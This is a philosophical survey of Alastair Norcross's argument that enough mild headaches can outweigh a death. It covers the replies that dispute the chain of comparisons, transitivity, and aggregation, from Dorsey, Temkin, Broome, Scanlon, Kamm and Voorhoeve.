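# Can enough headaches outweigh a death? Norcross's argument and the replies

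## What did Norcross argue in 1997?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether many small harms, each to a different person, can together be worse than a grave harm to one person. A standard example compares mild headaches with a death. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one premature death. He also argued that a large family of moral theories must therefore permit, at least in principle, killing one person to prevent that many headaches, and that this conclusion is easier to accept than it sounds.

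Derek Parfit had already seen in 1978 that adding up claims across people leads to a conclusion of this kind, as Julius Schönherr notes in *Still Lives for Headaches* (2017). Schönherr counts John Broome with Norcross among those who think headaches can outweigh a life, and Alex Voorhoeve, Dale Dorsey and Larry Temkin among those who think they can't.

### The case

Norcross imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches. The headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person, in which case they will stop at once. Nothing else can end them sooner. Norcross asks whether the killing is permissible.

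Norcross addresses the question to consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is permissible depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. So a consequentialist compares two worlds, one with the headaches and one with the extra death. If the world with the death is at least as good, the killing is permissible.

Comparing the worlds requires some aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people to decide which outcome is better or which act is right. Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, later described aggregation about value as the claim that harms and benefits of different sizes trade off against each other in determining how good a state of affairs is overall. If they do, and each additional headache makes a world a little worse, it is natural to think that enough headaches would make a world worse than one death would. For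 a consequentialist, this leads to what Norcross calls *life for headaches*, the claim that for some finite number of headaches, one may kill an innocent person to avoid them.

The claim about value, that enough headaches are worse than a death, is separate from the claim about permissibility, that one may kill to prevent them. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, can accept that the world with the death is better but deny that anyone may bring it about by killing. Consequentialists cannot do this, because on their view the ranking of outcomes determines what is permissible. To avoid life for headaches, they have to deny that enough headaches are worse than a death.

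(Norcross assumes that a consequentialist ranking is the same for everyone. A theory on which my own killings count as specially bad from where I stand might escape, but he leaves open whether such a theory would still be consequentialist and writes for those who accept the common ranking.)

### From a death down to a headache

One way to dispute the ranking is to say that there isn't one. According to a claim that Norcross labels *Incomparable*, a premature death is neither better nor worse than any number of minor headaches, and the two are not equal or roughly equal either. He thinks this is the wrong tool. People who recoil from the killing usually believe that one *must* let the headaches continue, and it is hard to get such a lopsided verdict out of a claim that treats both options alike. What one does get depends on how one states the consequentialist test:

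- *Con 1*: an act is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as every alternative.
- *Con 2*: an act is permissible if and only if no alternative is better.

The two tests always agree when all the options are comparable. When options are incomparable, the tests give different results, and neither result is the one the consequentialist wanted. Under Con 1, the killing is impermissible because it isn't at least as good as leaving people with their headaches. But leaving people with their headaches is impermissible for the same reason, so the agent does wrong either way. Under Con 2, both options are permissible, including the killing.

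So she needs to say outright that the death is worse. Norcross uses the name *Less* for the claim that any number of fairly minor headaches is less bad than one premature death. I suspect most people believe something like it before they think about it for long.

 

Norcross approaches Less through a stronger principle, *Less′*, which says that if a misfortune is worse for a person than a mild headache, then one person's suffering it is worse than any number of people having mild headaches. Suppose a mild ankle sprain is slightly worse than a mild headache. Less′ then implies that one mild sprain is worse than billions of mild headaches, which hardly anyone will accept. So Less′ is false, and at least one harm is worse than a mild headache but not as bad as enough mild headaches.

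That alone does not undermine Less. It gives only one comparison, near the bottom of a scale that has death at the top. Norcross then makes the same judgment about more serious misfortunes. A broken ankle is worse than a mild sprain, but many sprains are worse than one broken ankle. He generalises that enough cases of any misfortune except the very worst will outweigh a single case of something more serious. Near the top of the scale, he suggests that some kind of mutilation would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. The generalisation is a further judgment that does not follow from the falsity of Less′.

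Put together, these judgments form a sequence that Norcross calls *S*. ("Better" here just means "less bad".)

- One death is better than n₁ mutilations.
- n₁ mutilations are better than n₂ cases of some lesser misfortune.
- The sequence continues downwards, each comparison starting from the harm that ended the one before.
- nₘ₋₂ broken ankles are better than nₘ₋₁ mild ankle sprains.
- nₘ₋₁ mild ankle sprains are better than nₘ mild headaches.

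The last premise is that "better than" is transitive, which means that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Applying transitivity along the whole of S gives the result that one death is better than nₘ mild headaches. Since nₘ is finite, Less is false. Philosophers call this sort of reasoning a chain argument.

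Norcross also gives a short numerical version, *S′*. One death is better than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than ten billion mild headaches. This assumes a rate of ten thousand headaches per broken leg. Someone who finds that too low can use a million per leg instead, which raises the total to a trillion headaches. Since the exact figures don't matter, stopping the argument requires holding that at some link *no* number of the milder harm could outweigh the more serious one.

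The rate per leg also shows where the argument relies on aggregation. Perhaps ten thousand headaches are worse than one broken leg. To get from there to the second step of S′, one has to multiply both sides by a million, which assumes that the comparison still holds for a million legs and a million batches of headaches. Most consequentialists routinely accept this assumption, but people who doubt that harms to different people add up at all dispute it.

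Schönherr, following Dorsey, sets out the argument as four premises: a headache is bad; bads aggregate across people; for every bad there is a lesser bad, enough of which outweighs it; and "worse than" is transitive. Few people will want to deny the first premise. A critic could reject the second by refusing to aggregate harms, either altogether or only when they differ too much in seriousness (partial aggregation). A critic could instead reject transitivity, or reject the third premise by holding that some harm is lexically worse than all lesser harms, meaning that a single instance of it is worse than any number of them. A deontologist can also accept all four premises and still refuse to kill.

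Norcross takes none of these options. He keeps transitivity, which he calls overwhelmingly plausible, and spends about seventeen pages, half the paper, defending it against arguments drawn from Warren Quinn and Larry Temkin. An AI-generated abstract posted online gives the false impression that he saves consequentialism by rejecting transitivity.

### The speed-limit comparison

Norcross has argued that consequentialists must accept life for headaches, which sounds terrible. He admits that a reader might understandably take this as an attack on consequentialism. He spends the rest of the paper trying to show that life for headaches isn't so bad, because nearly everyone already accepts something much like it.

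Norcross's example is the speed limit on American highways. Higher limits cause more deaths from accidents, and also from particulate pollution, because cars burn more fuel at higher speeds. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives each year, and the benefit of not having one is convenience. Yet few people think the government does wrong by not imposing it. Norcross uses the name *lives for convenience* for the belief that we have no moral obligation to impose a national speed limit of 50 mph or less. Some people respond that he has persuaded them, and that we ought to have the lower limit. He then asks them about 40 mph, 30 mph, and finally a ban on private cars, and very few agree to every step.

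If lives for convenience is true and life for headaches is obviously false, there should be some morally important difference between them. Norcross examines eight possible differences.

One proposed difference between the speed limit case and the headache case is that nobody can identify the particular people who die because the limit is 65 and not 50, whereas the headache case has a definite victim. Norcross replies with two stories in which freak accidents kill almost everyone in New York City. In one, the governor has the national guard round up the few survivors, write down their names and kill them. In the other, the governor drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, so that nobody can ever find out who the survivors were. Not knowing who they were plainly does not excuse the governor in the second story.

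A defender of the difference might go further and say there is no fact about which victims would have lived under a lower limit. Norcross responds with a case in which a dictator has condemned two prisoners, Smith and Jones, to die by gas at noon. The president decides to spare one of them and has a truly random computer choose, with an even number saving Smith and an odd number saving Jones. A minute before noon the vice president unplugs the computer, and both men die. If he hadn't, one of them would have lived, though there is no fact about which. Norcross concludes that the vice president has still done something as bad as killing one person.

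These replies seem right to me as far as they go.

Norcross adds that people do respond more strongly to a known victim. One child whose story is on television may attract more donations than thousands of children in a distant disaster. He uses this to explain why trading a life for headaches looks worse than it is. But *Handout 12* (2009), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the paper for an ethics course, points out that the same effect could just as well explain why people fail to notice how bad higher speed limits are, since they don't know who the victims will be.

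Three more candidates concern the victims' own part in the system: they live in a democracy that chose its speed limits, they benefit from fast roads like everybody else, and they accept the risks of driving. Norcross replies each time that this isn't true of all the victims. Only about 39 percent of eligible voters voted in the 1994 congressional elections, children could not vote at all, and speed limits were not a campaign issue. Some victims are pedestrians, and some breathe the pollution without ever going near a car. Many adults have no other way to reach a grocer or a doctor, so their acceptance of the risk is not very free.

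Norcross also adds the missing features to the headache case. In one version, the victim is one of the headache sufferers, and her headache is cured before she is killed. In another, the victim is a child chosen at random from those whose parents had agreed to the draw. Neither change makes the killing seem much better.

This group of replies is less secure than the previous one. A defender of fast roads need not say that every eventual victim voted, benefited and consented. She can say that the policy gave nearly everyone a good prospect at the outset, a small convenience in exchange for a very small risk, and that this is what justifies it. Curing a woman's headache and then shooting her offers her no such prospect. (Norcross took up small risks directly the following year, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998).)

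The sixth candidate is uncertainty, since higher speed limits will almost certainly cause deaths but are not certain to. Norcross replies by imagining that the person sacrificed to prevent the headaches is forced to play Russian roulette with a revolver that has a thousand chambers, only one of them empty. Her small chance of surviving doesn't make this seem any more acceptable.

### Killing, letting die and the drowning baby

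The two remaining differences are probably the ones most people would have named first. A government that declines to lower the speed limit arguably lets people die rather than killing them, and it foresees the deaths without intending them. In the headache case, someone kills intentionally.

Norcross grants, for the sake of argument, that the distinctions between killing and letting die, and between intending and foreseeing a death, make sense and carry moral weight. Killing might be only *proportionately* worse than letting die, so that killing one person is as bad as letting ten die, or a hundred. In that case, if convenience for enough people can justify letting someone die, convenience for proportionately more people can justify killing someone. To block life for headaches altogether, killing would have to be *lexically* worse, meaning that killing one person is worse than letting any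 number die. The same reasoning applies to intending a death rather than foreseeing it.

He tells a story about Jane, a crack shot, to show that this is too strong even when the two distinctions are combined. Someone has hidden a trigger in Disneyland that will set off a bomb, destroying all life on Earth, if it detects anyone in the park at noon. With ten seconds to go, Jane sees that Dick, who is absent-minded and hard of hearing, is still inside. She can prevent the explosion only by shooting him dead. Shooting him would be intentionally killing one person, but it can't be worse than letting everyone die, including Dick and herself, even though she would only foresee those deaths and not intend them.

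This argument is strong against a consequentialist but has a gap when used against other people. Someone might think that saving humanity can justify killing Dick, and that convenience can sometimes justify letting people die, but that no amount of convenience or headache relief can justify a killing. On this view, killing is neither lexically worse than letting die nor just proportionately worse. A consequentialist can't hold this view because she has a single transitive ranking. If enough deaths outweigh a killing, and enough conveniences outweigh each death, then enough conveniences outweigh the killing. But a deontologist doesn't derive permissions from such a ranking, so she doesn't need to link the two judgments.

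Norcross has another reply, which removes the killing from the headache case and so does not rely on ranking killings against deaths. In *Drowning baby*, a neighbouring town suffers an hour of minor headaches every afternoon. Fred has the only known cure, and only one train can get him there before the headaches start. On his way to the station he sees a baby drowning in a pond. He can easily save her, but then he will miss the train and the whole town will have its headaches. If he goes on, the baby will die, though Fred will not have killed her or intended her death. *Life for headaches 2* is the claim that, for some finite number of headaches, Fred may leave her to drown.

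This sounds about as bad as the original. So people can't be objecting to trading a life for headaches only because somebody kills, and the distinction between killing and letting die can't explain why they object to that trade but tolerate the speed limit. But the example also creates a problem for Norcross, because the trade still looks wrong when everything else that might have been objectionable is removed. A reader could reasonably conclude that the trade itself is the problem, and go back to looking for what makes speed limits different.

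In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the lecturer offers considerations on both sides. If killing is proportionately worse than letting die, but by an enormous factor, then life for headaches may be true only for a number of headaches too large for anyone to have an intuition about, and we ought to refuse the trade in every case we can assess. On the other hand, people routinely fund research into athlete's foot, but would not fund research into a disease so rare that it kills a single person. That looks like leaving someone to die for the sake of many minor complaints, and few object. The lecturer asks why Fred's case is different, but does not answer. The lecturer also raises two doubts about the speed-limit comparison. Perhaps bad driving causes the deaths, not the limit, and perhaps very low limits would take away some of people's freedom as well as their convenience.

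Norcross's conclusion is modest. He has looked for a difference that would make one claim true and the other false, has not found one, and leaves it to those who still think life for headaches is false to find one. Until they do, he says, life for headaches is "not a decisive strike" against consequentialism.

Michael Ridge disagreed with Norcross, and Norcross (1998) replied in *Speed Limits, Human Lives, and Convenience*. As the title suggests, the exchange was about the speed-limit comparison. That comparison is meant to make life for headaches easier to accept, but it isn't part of the derivation. If it fails, consequentialists who accept S and transitivity and reject Incomparable are still committed to life for headaches, though they would need another way to reconcile themselves to it.

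## Can the chain of comparisons be broken?

Someone who ranks outcomes and still believes Less has two ways to resist S. She can deny one of its comparisons, or accept them all and deny that "better than" is transitive.

### Life projects

Death is the obvious place to break the chain. If one death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes, the first comparison in S is false. Norcross replies that one person's death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously believes that. He finds a break lower down the chain even less plausible, but he doesn't argue for this, and Dale Dorsey defends a break there.

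Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, starts from an account of well-being in which a person's global projects matter most. These are the plans and relationships that shape all or much of her life, and that she genuinely endorses with full awareness of what they involve. Becoming a philosopher is an example, unlike taking out the garbage. On this account, any harm that stops someone fulfilling a global project is worse than any number of harms that don't. Since death stops people fulfilling their global projects and a mild headache doesn't, no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death.

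This makes Norcross's challenge easier to meet. Mutilating everyone would presumably wreck many projects, so Dorsey doesn't have to say that it is less bad than a single death. He also doesn't have to say that a few more minutes of life are worth more than any other good, because the threshold concerns projects, not length of life.

Dorsey admits that people's own attitudes don't fully establish lexical superiority. Someone may value her project however many headaches it actually involves, but for the project to be better than *any* amount of headaches, she would also have to be disposed never to trade it away. Dorsey concedes that his thesis is to this extent "not fully subjective".

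Schönherr objects to what Dorsey's view implies near the threshold. In Schönherr's example, Bob's life project is to become a trombonist. Ann can either give Bob headaches that make the trombone unbearable, in which case he will take up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone in the world headaches that are not quite bad enough to upset their most seriously endorsed plans. If she does nothing, both will happen. Dorsey's view implies that she should spare Bob, which is very hard to believe.

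Dorsey could reply that only the loss of *every* possible project crosses the threshold. Schönherr then has Ann choose between sparing Bob migraines that would leave him unable to pursue anything and sparing billions of people very strong headaches that would make them give up almost all their projects but keep at least one. Sparing Bob still looks wrong. The vagueness of "life project" doesn't solve the problem, which also arises in clear cases. A million people could have terrible migraines for a month without any of them losing a project, and that would be worse than Bob's switch to the flute.

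These examples seriously weaken Dorsey's threshold, but they don't show that every link in S holds. A link can fail even if one instance of a harm doesn't outweigh every possible number of the next harm.

### Steps that shrink

Dorsey thought he had to reject the premise that every bad can be outweighed by enough of some lesser bad. John Broome replied in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010) that Dorsey didn't need to reject it, because it doesn't imply that enough headaches outweigh a death.

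A convergent series shows why the chain may never reach a headache, even if every harm in it can be outweighed by enough of a lesser one. Give a death a severity of 100 and a mild headache a severity of 1. Suppose that enough harms of severity 75 outweigh a death, enough of severity 62.5 outweigh those, enough of severity 56.25 outweigh those, and so on, with each drop half the size of the one before. The drops 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … sum to 50, so the severity after *k* steps, 50 + 50/2ᵏ, is always above 50.

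Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, finds the same mistake in Dorsey, Temkin and Parfit. His main target is Parfit's argument that some huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. He traces the mistake to the order of "every" and "some". It may be true that for every outcome there is some reduction in severity that greater numbers can make up for, but the chain needs there to be some single size of reduction that greater numbers can make up for at every step.

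S doesn't involve this fallacy, because Norcross supposes a finite list that ends in headaches. Schönherr, who accepts Broome's point but calls it a formal glitch, gives a partial list of this kind, in which the steps can't shrink endlessly. It starts with a young person's death and goes down through serious migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, and eventually to one minute of a barely noticeable headache.

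Broome also answers the argument from finite lists. If "worse than" is transitive, there is a finite sequence of worsening outcomes from the first harm to the last if and only if some number of the last harm is worse than the first. Anyone who doubts the conclusion should therefore doubt that there is such a sequence, and Broome thinks intuition is too imprecise to settle the matter.

That seems too quick as a reply to Norcross. The equivalence does show that S can't get its support from a general feeling that small steps are harmless. But people can also judge the steps one at a time. To stop Schönherr's list, it might have to be true that some number of people with migraines six days a week is worse than a death, but that no number of people with migraines five days a week is. Broome's point makes a break like that coherent. It doesn't make it easy to believe. (Broome himself is not trying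 to rescue Less.)

### A ceiling on headaches

One way to break the chain is to cap the total badness of headaches. Suppose each further headache adds a little less than the one before, so that the total approaches 10 without reaching it. A mild sprain scores 2, a death scores 100, and sprains add up without limit. Then enough headaches outweigh one sprain, so Less′ is still false. But no number of headaches outweighs six sprains, which score 12.

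The cap therefore breaks the last link of S, between sprains and headaches, because by then the chain has reached a number of sprains whose total is above 100. All the earlier links can still hold. If other harms have ceilings too, the chain breaks sooner, at the first harm whose ceiling is no higher than the total the chain has reached.

For the same reason, the cap blocks the multiplication in S′ from one broken leg to a million.

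The drawback is that the badness of a headache then depends on how many other people have one. The billionth sufferer is in as much pain as the first, yet her headache adds almost nothing to the total. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, makes a similar complaint about capping the badness of long pains, using an example he credits to Caspar Hare. The example compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means immediate death, and tails means *n* years of pain and then death. In the second, heads means a candy bar and then death, and tails means the same pain for *m* times as long. For a large enough *m*, the first gamble is surely better. But if the badness of pain has a ceiling and *n* is already large, making the pain last even a billion times as long may matter less than the candy bar.

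A defender of Less might put up with this. She would then keep her view about deaths and headaches by accepting a strange view about headaches alone.

### Two years of torture against a hangnail

The other way to resist the argument is to accept every comparison in the chain but deny that the conclusion follows. In 1996 Larry Temkin argued that the last item in a sequence can be better than the first even if every step is a change for the worse. If he is right, a consequentialist can accept both S and Less. Temkin's example, which comes from Stuart Rachels, uses one person's very long life instead of many people and relies on three claims.

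- *Claim 1*: any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts twice as long.
- *Claim 2*: unpleasant experiences range along a continuum from extreme torture to the mild discomfort of a hangnail.
- *Claim 3*: mild discomfort for the whole of one's life is better than two years of excruciating torture, however long the life.

The argument compares a series of lives, equally long and all worth living overall. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, life B four years of pain almost as intense, life C eight years of slightly milder pain, and so on. By life Y the pain is only that of a mildly annoying hangnail, but after 24 doublings it lasts 2²⁵ years, or more than 32 million. By claim 1, A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Y. It follows by transitivity that A is better than Y, but by claim 3, Y is better than A.

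Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, reply that preferences can satisfy Temkin's and Rachels's assumptions and still be transitive. The trouble is again that the steps may shrink and never arrive. Pummer repairs the argument by fixing the size of a step and assuming a finite list of intensities, each barely perceptibly milder than the last. The conflict is then real. (Temkin's considered view, as Pummer reports it, is that transitivity and the other claims are incompatible, and that he is loath to give up any of them.)

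Norcross gives up claim 3. He says our intuitions about such lives are unreliable, because nobody can imagine a hangnail that lasts 32 million years and few people know what two years of torture would be like. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. He thinks A would clearly no longer seem worse if the torture came in bursts of ten seconds every five years.

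The point about imagination is good, but the scaling is more doubtful. Two years of torture don't hurt less because a longer life surrounds them, and someone who accepts claim 3 already denies that torture and hangnails trade off at a fixed rate. She has no reason to think that shrinking both by the same factor leaves the comparison unchanged.

Temkin replies that the lives might be much shorter. A person can go from red to violet in twelve small steps, and perhaps twelve small steps also cover the range of pain. Doubling two years twelve times gives only 8,192 years. Norcross answers that colours have no natural order from worse to better. It makes no sense to ask whether a year of yellow is preferable to two years of yellowish green, so the colour case doesn't show whether each of twelve steps of pain would be small enough for claim 1.

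In another version, Temkin scores torture at 100 and an uncomfortable limp at 11, a ratio of about nine to one. Two days of torture become 5.6 years of the limp after ten steps, each of which cuts the intensity by a fifth and doubles the duration. Norcross, who had such a limp while recovering from torn ankle ligaments, says the fresh tear was far more than nine times as bad as the limp, and torture would be many times worse than the tear.

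Temkin can still say that creatures with a narrower range of pain are *possible*, and that one possible counterexample is enough. Norcross compares this with crossing his back yard, which takes him forty strides. A creature with longer legs might do it in ten, and so might he if the yard were shorter, but nobody with his stride could cross this yard in ten. Temkin similarly needs a creature whose pains are as far apart as torture and a hangnail, with only a few steps between them, each small enough for claim 1. It isn't obvious that such a creature is possible.

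### Does claim 4 beg the question?

Norcross also argues, without appealing to transitivity, that claim 3 clashes with claim 1. He calls a life *miserable* if its pain makes it worse than an otherwise identical life with any amount of hangnail pain instead. Claim 3 implies that A is miserable, but Y plainly isn't. Norcross then adds *claim 4*: if two equally long lives differ only in their pains, a miserable one is better than the other only if the other is miserable too.

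Somewhere between A and Y there is a first life that isn't miserable. The life just before it is miserable, so claim 4 implies that it isn't better than the next one, but claim 1 implies that it is. Norcross concludes that claims 1, 3 and 4 can't all be true.

Claim 4 is transitivity applied to one kind of case, in which the third life compared contains only a hangnail. Let *x* be a miserable life and *h* any matching life with a hangnail, so that *x* is worse than *h*. If *y* is worse than *x*, transitivity implies that *y* is worse than *h*, and so *y* is miserable. Someone who takes the sequence from A to Y as a counterexample to transitivity already thinks that transitivity fails in some case of this kind.

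Norcross saw the danger, and in a note he asks the reader to treat misery as an intrinsic feature of a life, like being over six feet tall, rather than a relation, like being taller than Dick. But he defines misery by comparison with hangnail lives. Temkin also defends the view that how good something is may depend on what it is compared with, and on that view there need be no intrinsic feature of the kind Norcross wants.

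Pummer gives a better defence of a similar principle. He argues that if enough extra duration always makes up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains directly, it should also do so when we compare each of them with a third pain. Transitivity entails this narrower principle but isn't entailed by it, and someone could find the principle plausible because it treats like cases alike. So claim 4 needn't be circular. It won't convince someone who has already given up transitivity, but it does show that she must also give up something else she probably believed.

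Norcross keeps claim 1 and rejects claim 3, but the clash alone doesn't require that choice. A defender of Less can accept transitivity and claim 4 and reject claim 1 instead, which means denying a link in the chain.

The case of Bart and Lisa attacks claim 3 directly. Each chooses first between two lives:

- 1,000 years, of which two are torture and 998 are bliss
- 100 years just like bliss except for a mild hangnail throughout

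Norcross supposes that 1,000 years containing two years of torture and 998 of bliss are as choiceworthy as 100 years with a hangnail. Lisa chooses the first and Bart the second. Each can then add either 10,000 years of bliss or 10,900 years with a hangnail, which are also equally choiceworthy because the extra 900 years make up for the hangnail. Lisa adds the bliss and Bart adds the hangnail years, so both have 11,000 years in total. Lisa's include two years of torture and 10,998 of bliss, while Bart has a hangnail throughout. Norcross says that neither life is better, because neither person chose worse at either stage. But claim 3 implies that Lisa's life is worse.

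This works only if equally good parts make equally good wholes. One could argue for that in two steps, swapping first the opening segments and then the extensions, but combining the two resulting equalities assumes that "equally good" is transitive. Temkin might well reject that assumption. The example still gives anyone undecided about transitivity a reason to distrust claim 3.

### Vague and incommensurable links

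Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he goes up by one, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn concluded that the man's preferences aren't transitive. If the man really is just as comfortable after each step, then with more money he is also better off after each step, and "better than" isn't transitive either.

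Norcross denies that every step leaves him just as comfortable. Suppose he compares each setting with 0 and presses "Yes", "No" or "It's indeterminate" when asked whether they feel the same. There must be a first setting at which he doesn't press "Yes". He concludes that some steps do change his comfort, even if the only change is that it becomes indeterminate whether the setting feels the same as 0.

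A defender of Less can respond to S in a similar way, without saying that any particular link is plainly false. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, illustrates this with an invented relation. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose we start with an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly lower the intensity slightly while doubling the length. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, and the relation is transitive, yet a barely noticeable pleasure can't outdo an ecstatic one. At some step the pleasure stops being ecstatic, but because "ecstatic" is vague, there need not be a particular step at which this definitely happens. Thomas thinks that "better than" may be vague in the same way, in which case some link fails but no particular link definitely does.

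Others say that neighbouring items are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that some steps in Parfit's population sequence are only "almost better", a relation that isn't transitive, and they see parallels in other chain arguments.

This kind of break works only if the incommensurability persists no matter how many of the lesser harms are added. If a million headaches are incommensurable with some group of sprains but a trillion are worse, a trillion headaches will keep the chain intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that Ruth Chang, who defends a relation of this sort, finds such persistence generally implausible. Two careers may be hard to rank, for example, but a large enough rise in salary for one will usually make it better. She thinks chain arguments may be an exception.

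Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that both strategies formally block the argument against transitivity. But when the first item is supposed to be worse than any amount of the last, as Less requires, the incommensurability or vagueness has to be especially acute, or "radical" in their terms. They regard this as a significant drawback.

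Broome goes further and says that neither vagueness nor incommensurability is what breaks the chain. Incommensurability can persist however large the numbers grow only if there is already a level of severity below which greater numbers can't help. That level breaks the chain by itself, even if every comparison is sharp. A puzzle built from small steps doesn't prove vagueness either. If each coin in a row is heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect, there is still a sharp point at which the coins stop being heavier than average.

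An incommensurable link stops a consequentialist from concluding that one death is better than the headaches, but it doesn't show that the death is worse. If the death and the headaches are themselves incommensurable, she is back to Incomparable, which gives her no basis for singling out the killing as wrong.

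## Can morality count numbers and still ignore the headaches?

Someone who isn't a consequentialist can grant Norcross that enough headaches are worse than a death and still deny that anyone should let a person die to prevent them. Philosophers who argue this way usually discuss rescues and not killings, so their arguments apply more directly to Fred and the drowning baby than to Norcross's original case. But if it is wrong to let the baby drown to prevent headaches, however many, it can hardly be right to kill her to prevent them.

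It is hard to ignore the headaches without also ignoring numbers where they plainly seem to matter, such as when a rescuer can save either one person or five.

### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A person's grounds for rejecting a principle have to be personal, so she can object to what it would do to her but can't add other people's burdens to her own.

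In Scanlon's Transmitter Room example, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and nobody can help him without interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon compared the technician's complaint with each viewer's individually. The technician's is far stronger than any single viewer's, so we should help him however many viewers there are. By the same reasoning, we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches.

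If we compare complaints one person at a time, a headache loses to a death, but so does every other lesser harm, and equal harms tie. Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer can reach either one stranger on one rock or two on another. All three have the same complaint about being left behind. In 1977 John Taurek accepted that the numbers don't count in such cases, and said he would flip a coin. Scanlon wanted the rescuer to save the two, and offered a tie-breaking argument. The single stranger's claim balances the claim of one of the two. If the rescuer may still save the single stranger, the other member of the pair can complain that the rescuer is allowed to decide as if he weren't there, which gives his life less significance than everyone else's.

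Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this doesn't give any individual a sufficient personal reason to reject the principle. Each of the two wants to live, but so does the single stranger, and having one's presence make no difference is not a further harm beyond death.

Zhang (2024) raises other problems in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*. A lottery weighted two to one would also let the extra person make a difference. And if enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, some number of them must first tie with it, and then it is unclear why headaches can't do the same. Scanlon's answer in 1998 was that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be *relevant* to it. Zhang objects that Scanlon neither explains relevance nor shows that a contractualist may use it.

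### Scanlon's change of mind

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (October 2025), Scanlon called his complete ban on aggregation a mistake. He accepts Otsuka's objection. He also thinks that one-to-one comparison never fit contractualism, which requires principles that take everyone's reasons into account.

His new argument puts the adding up inside one person's deliberation, where it should be harmless. A father deciding whether to stay late and revise a paper may have two reasons to go home: his wife wants help with a project, and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Having both reasons can make a difference to his decision. The single stranger on the rock likewise has to consider the reasons of both other people before she rejects a principle that lets the rescuer save them. One of their reasons balances hers, so neither can decide the matter. The other remains, so she can't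 reasonably reject the principle.

That makes it permissible to save the larger group. To show that it is *required*, suppose there are four people on one rock and three on another. One of the four wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three. She can't appeal to her companions' reasons, because they aren't hers. But if the rescuer follows a different principle, her companions will live, and their three reasons balance those of the three on the other rock, leaving her own reason unopposed.

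All of this covers only equal harms, so it doesn't exclude the headaches. For unequal harms we would need to know how many paraplegias counterbalance a death, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account. He excludes trivial harms by arguing that they aren't relevant. He now treats relevance as a moral question that depends on people's relations to each other as well as on the size of the harms. The television company may owe its viewers an uninterrupted match, which is a good reason not to schedule routine maintenance during it. But the technician's agony cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no claims to add up. If promised enjoyment doesn't count against the agony, the enjoyment of unrelated strangers presumably doesn't either.

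Scanlon's later view is more plausible than his 1998 view but explains less. He used to derive the verdict about trivial harms by comparing people's complaints. Now he must first judge that we don't owe it to people to consider their small benefits when someone else is in agony, which is close to what Norcross disputes. Scanlon concedes that his theory explains less because relevance is itself a moral matter.

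Zhang hopes to keep more of the explanation by separating a rule's justification from its content. On this view, only single individuals' reasons can justify a rule, but individuals may have strong personal reasons to want rescuers to follow a rule that counts numbers. Zhang argues that an ideal of equal consideration gives them such reasons when the choice is between saving some lives and either saving others or preventing paraplegias, but that an interest in avoiding a headache is too trivial to count against a life at all.

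### The sore throat

Frances Kamm did much to develop the idea of relevance. In her best-known case, we can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. If every benefit counts, the sore throat breaks the tie. Kamm thinks it shouldn't, because by her *principle of irrelevant utilities*, some gains and losses are too small to count when other people have much more at stake.

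Kamm supports this by arguing that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save a stranger's life. Since this is true of each sufferer, she argues, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life. An aggregationist will accept that each person has this duty but question whether the conclusion follows. One person's duty to bear a sore throat to save a life doesn't obviously imply that a billion people must each bear one to save the same life.

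Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, explain the case by fairness instead. A coin toss would give each of the two dying people a 50% chance. Letting the sore throat decide takes that chance away from one of them, and no number of sore throats can outweigh that loss. An aggregationist will dispute that last claim too. They add that this explanation creates new problem cases for theories of aggregation, including some theories that seemed to handle Kamm's case. Steuwer shares the intuition in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, but cites several philosophers who think a trivial harm may properly break a tie.

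### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The most influential version of partial aggregation comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and he develops its rationale in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). *Aggregate Relevant Claims*, or ARC, has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if and only if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
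3. A claim is stronger the more help would raise the person's well-being, and the lower the level from which it would rise.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. One should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

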